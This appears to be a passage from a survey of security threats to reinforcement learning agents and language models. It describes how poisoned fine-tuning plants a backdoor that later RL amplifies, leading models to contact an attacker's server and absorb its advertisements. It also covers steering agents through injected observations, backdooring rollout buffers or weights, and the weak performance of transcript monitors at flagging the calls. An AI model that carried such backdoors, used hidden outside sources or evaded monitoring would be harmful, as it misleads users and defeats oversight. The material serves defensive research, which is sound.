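Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that further training on clean data can strengthen a backdoor rather than remove it. Their attacker poisons the examples used to fine-tune a language model before reinforcement learning begins. In the poisoned examples, the model sends the user's question to an outside server run by the attacker, which returns correct answers for the model to use.

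After fine-tuning, the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their responses. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean questions and an accurate reward. The training algorithm generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one of four answers uses the server and earns 1, and the other three are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful answer scores 0.75 above average, and training reinforces everything that produced that answer, including the call to the server.

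Qwen never called the server during the first 144 training steps but called it for nearly every question by step 300. Haiku's call rate reached about 98%. On questions from other datasets, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. In another version, the backdoor depended on a trigger phrase. Qwen's call rate on new questions containing the phrase rose from about 1% to 30%, while its rate on questions without the phrase stayed at zero.

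The server could also influence later answers. When its replies included an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen learned to copy it. On new questions about 3D printers, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the preference persisted when the model didn't contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement.

Testing the model before reinforcement learning would have given little warning. Reading its transcripts afterwards might help, but when a language model checked a sample, only one of the 22 responses it flagged was a real call to the server.

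The attack depends on conditions that are hard to meet. A Qwen model fine-tuned with a lower share of poisoned examples didn't learn the behavior. The server must stay reachable throughout training, and in these experiments it held the correct answer to every training and test question, which a real attacker could rarely arrange. Lai and colleagues consider the necessary access hard to obtain in practice.

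### Messages that matter only later

The attacker in TrojDRL can falsify rewards. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) considers a much weaker attacker, who can only add numbers to the agent's observation alongside the accurate ones. These added numbers have no effect on the task or the reward. The paper's real-world examples include tags on content in a recommender system and interactive billboards that appear in a self-driving car's training data.

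Such messages can't influence an agent that stores its policy in a table. Each state always comes with the same message during training, so the agent fills in one table entry per state and learns the same actions whatever the messages are. A neural network shares weights between states, so a message in one state can affect what it learns about another.

The attack has two phases. During training, the messages teach the network to respond strongly to the extra numbers. After training, the attacker sends different messages to steer the agent. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle. The attacker had never practised on that particular arm, but then made it reach for a yellow circle almost as well as an agent trained to do so.

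A further test separated the effects of training and deployment. When the arm received arbitrary messages during training, even an attacker who could practise on the finished policy couldn't steer it fully, so full control depended on the attacker's influence during training.

The attacker needs little access but a lot of practice. For the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, it practised on more than eight million agents, each trained from scratch. This took two hours on four graphics processors because the task is simple. Practising on self-driving cars as they train would take far more computation. As a first defence, Lu, Willi and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders may be able to control.

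### Access, cost, duration, visibility and repair

In the table, M marks entries based on measurements and R marks entries based on reasoning, including proofs. The measurements come from different tasks and attackers, so the entries in a row don't form a ranking.

| | Frozen agent misled after release | Learning agent given false feedback | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A live signal, the surroundings or an opponent; sometimes the weights (R) | Some of the rewards or ratings (R) | Training data, code or weights, then a way to present the trigger (R) |
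| Cost per effect | In five Atari games, attacking 25% of steps did as much damage as attacking all (M) | In simple choice problems, total tampering need grow only with the logarithm of time (R) | 0.025% of training images in TrojDRL (M), then one trigger per incident (R) |
| Duration | Usually until accurate input returns (R) | Until honest feedback outweighs the false feedback, if it ever does (R) | As long as the weights are in use (R); further training strengthened one backdoor (M) |
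| Visibility in testing | Ordinary play hid KataGo's weakness, but a trained opponent exposed it (M) | Tests before release can't cover later feedback (R); poisoned votes barely changed general-knowledge scores (M) | The robot reached its goal in 89.1% of normal runs, against 91.1% for a clean one (M) |
| Repair | Stopping the attacker ends the incident (R); retraining KataGo failed against new attacks (M) | Delete the false feedback and restore an earlier version (R) | Replace the weights and whatever corrupted them (R) |

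The percentages in the cost row are shares of a single game for the deployment-phase attack and of the whole training run for TrojDRL. In a game of 2,000 steps, 25% is 500 altered images, while 0.025% of TrojDRL's training run is 20,000. But the deployment-phase attacker has to alter images again in every new game, while the TrojDRL attacker then only has to show the patch. Attacks within each phase also differ in how much computing power they need. Xu and colleagues note that one earlier training-time attack used more than the agent's own training.

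If an agent with a backdoor keeps learning, Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress the planted behaviour if it lowers the reward and strengthen it if it raises the reward. But if the trigger never appears in ordinary use, the agent gets no direct experience from which to unlearn its response.

A frozen agent's natural weaknesses exist before release, so a developer may find them by attacking a copy of the agent. Backdoors are harder to find this way because the developer has to come across the right trigger, which could be a visible object or a sequence of moves by another agent.

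Retraining can also fail to repair an agent if the developer uses the same corrupted tools. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores an agent's recent experience. When the buffer detects the trigger, it alters the stored observations and rewards, so any policy trained with it acquires the backdoor. They argue that retraining can't help while that buffer remains. This follows from how the attack works, as does the remedy of installing a clean copy of the buffer before retraining.

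### Are deployment-phase attacks the more realistic threat?

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a common reason for concentrating on attacks after release. Developers usually train agents in isolated systems behind firewalls, while deployed agents tend to run on systems much closer to the public. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can rarely get into the systems where developers train agents.
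2. Outsiders can often reach the signals that a deployed agent receives.
3. Control of those signals is enough to cause serious harm.
4. Training has no other entrance that is as easy to use.

If all four are true, an attacker is more likely to succeed after release than before it.

Some evidence suggests that training systems are hard to enter. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of practitioners in which access to training data and models was often restricted. It concludes that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of the data. However, such restrictions do less against insiders. One scenario in *TrojanTO* (2025) involves an employee with legitimate access to the weights who secretly adds a backdoor.

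How easily an outsider can attack a deployed agent depends on which signal they need to change. Moving a pallet or sending a hostile email doesn't require a break-in, but forging a reading inside a robot usually does. Even the 2023 paper that argues attackers need no privileged access gives its attacker some write access. Fan and colleagues changed their real robot's inputs from inside its software. An intruder with that much control might be able to command the motors directly, without misleading the policy. The deployed robot may still be easier to break into than the developer's network, but an attack that depends on breaking in does require privileged access.

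An attacker who can reach a signal must also know how to manipulate it. Many of the most damaging attacks on observations used the policy's weights, and Demontis and colleagues find that only a minority of published attacks work in realistic black-box conditions. According to the practitioner survey, black-box attacks often need an impractical number of queries. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image must also finish before the scene changes. Demontis and colleagues describe a study that avoids this time limit by preparing one perturbation in advance that works in many states.

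Publishing an agent's weights gives anyone white-box knowledge of it, and some attacks, such as the cyclic strategy in Go and hostile emails, don't require the weights. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so a hostile email is more dangerous if the agent can make payments.

The claim that attackers have no other easy way into training is the weakest of the four. Developers routinely download trained policies and software libraries, and an attacker can corrupt these without entering any developer's network. Vyas and colleagues showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to a trained policy by editing its weights, using minutes of computing and no training data. The attacker could then upload the altered policy to a public site under a name similar to the original's. They tested the backdoor on six Atari games, where it also got past two defences.

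Attackers have reached machine-learning developers through the software supply chain. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that replaced a genuine one used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. That incident didn't involve a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy. To exploit such a backdoor, an attacker would also need someone to deploy the corrupted policy and then a chance to present the trigger.

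If an agent learns from its users, the public can already influence its training, so the training system is not much better protected than the deployed product. The argument that deployed agents are easier to attack than training systems is strongest for a robot that its maker trained in-house with trusted software and that no longer learns once it is working in a public place. Even then, the argument applies more to attacks through obstacles, stickers and other agents than to attacks that forge the robot's internal readings.

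Incident records can't yet show whether attackers prefer to strike during training or deployment. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but gives no count for attacks on reinforcement learning agents. Such a database would also miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered, and it might list a robot's swerve at an attacker's sticker as an ordinary malfunction.

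Field tests are scarce for both phases. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) demonstrates its intended behaviour on a real robot arm, but without running a poisoned policy, and leaves measurements for later work. The two experiments with small wheeled robots measured success rates, but under very different conditions. Fan and colleagues' attackers interfered with the robot's software throughout each run, while the attackers in the floor-patch experiment had controlled the robot's training and then needed only the printed patch. Comparing the two success rates therefore can't show which attack is more realistic.
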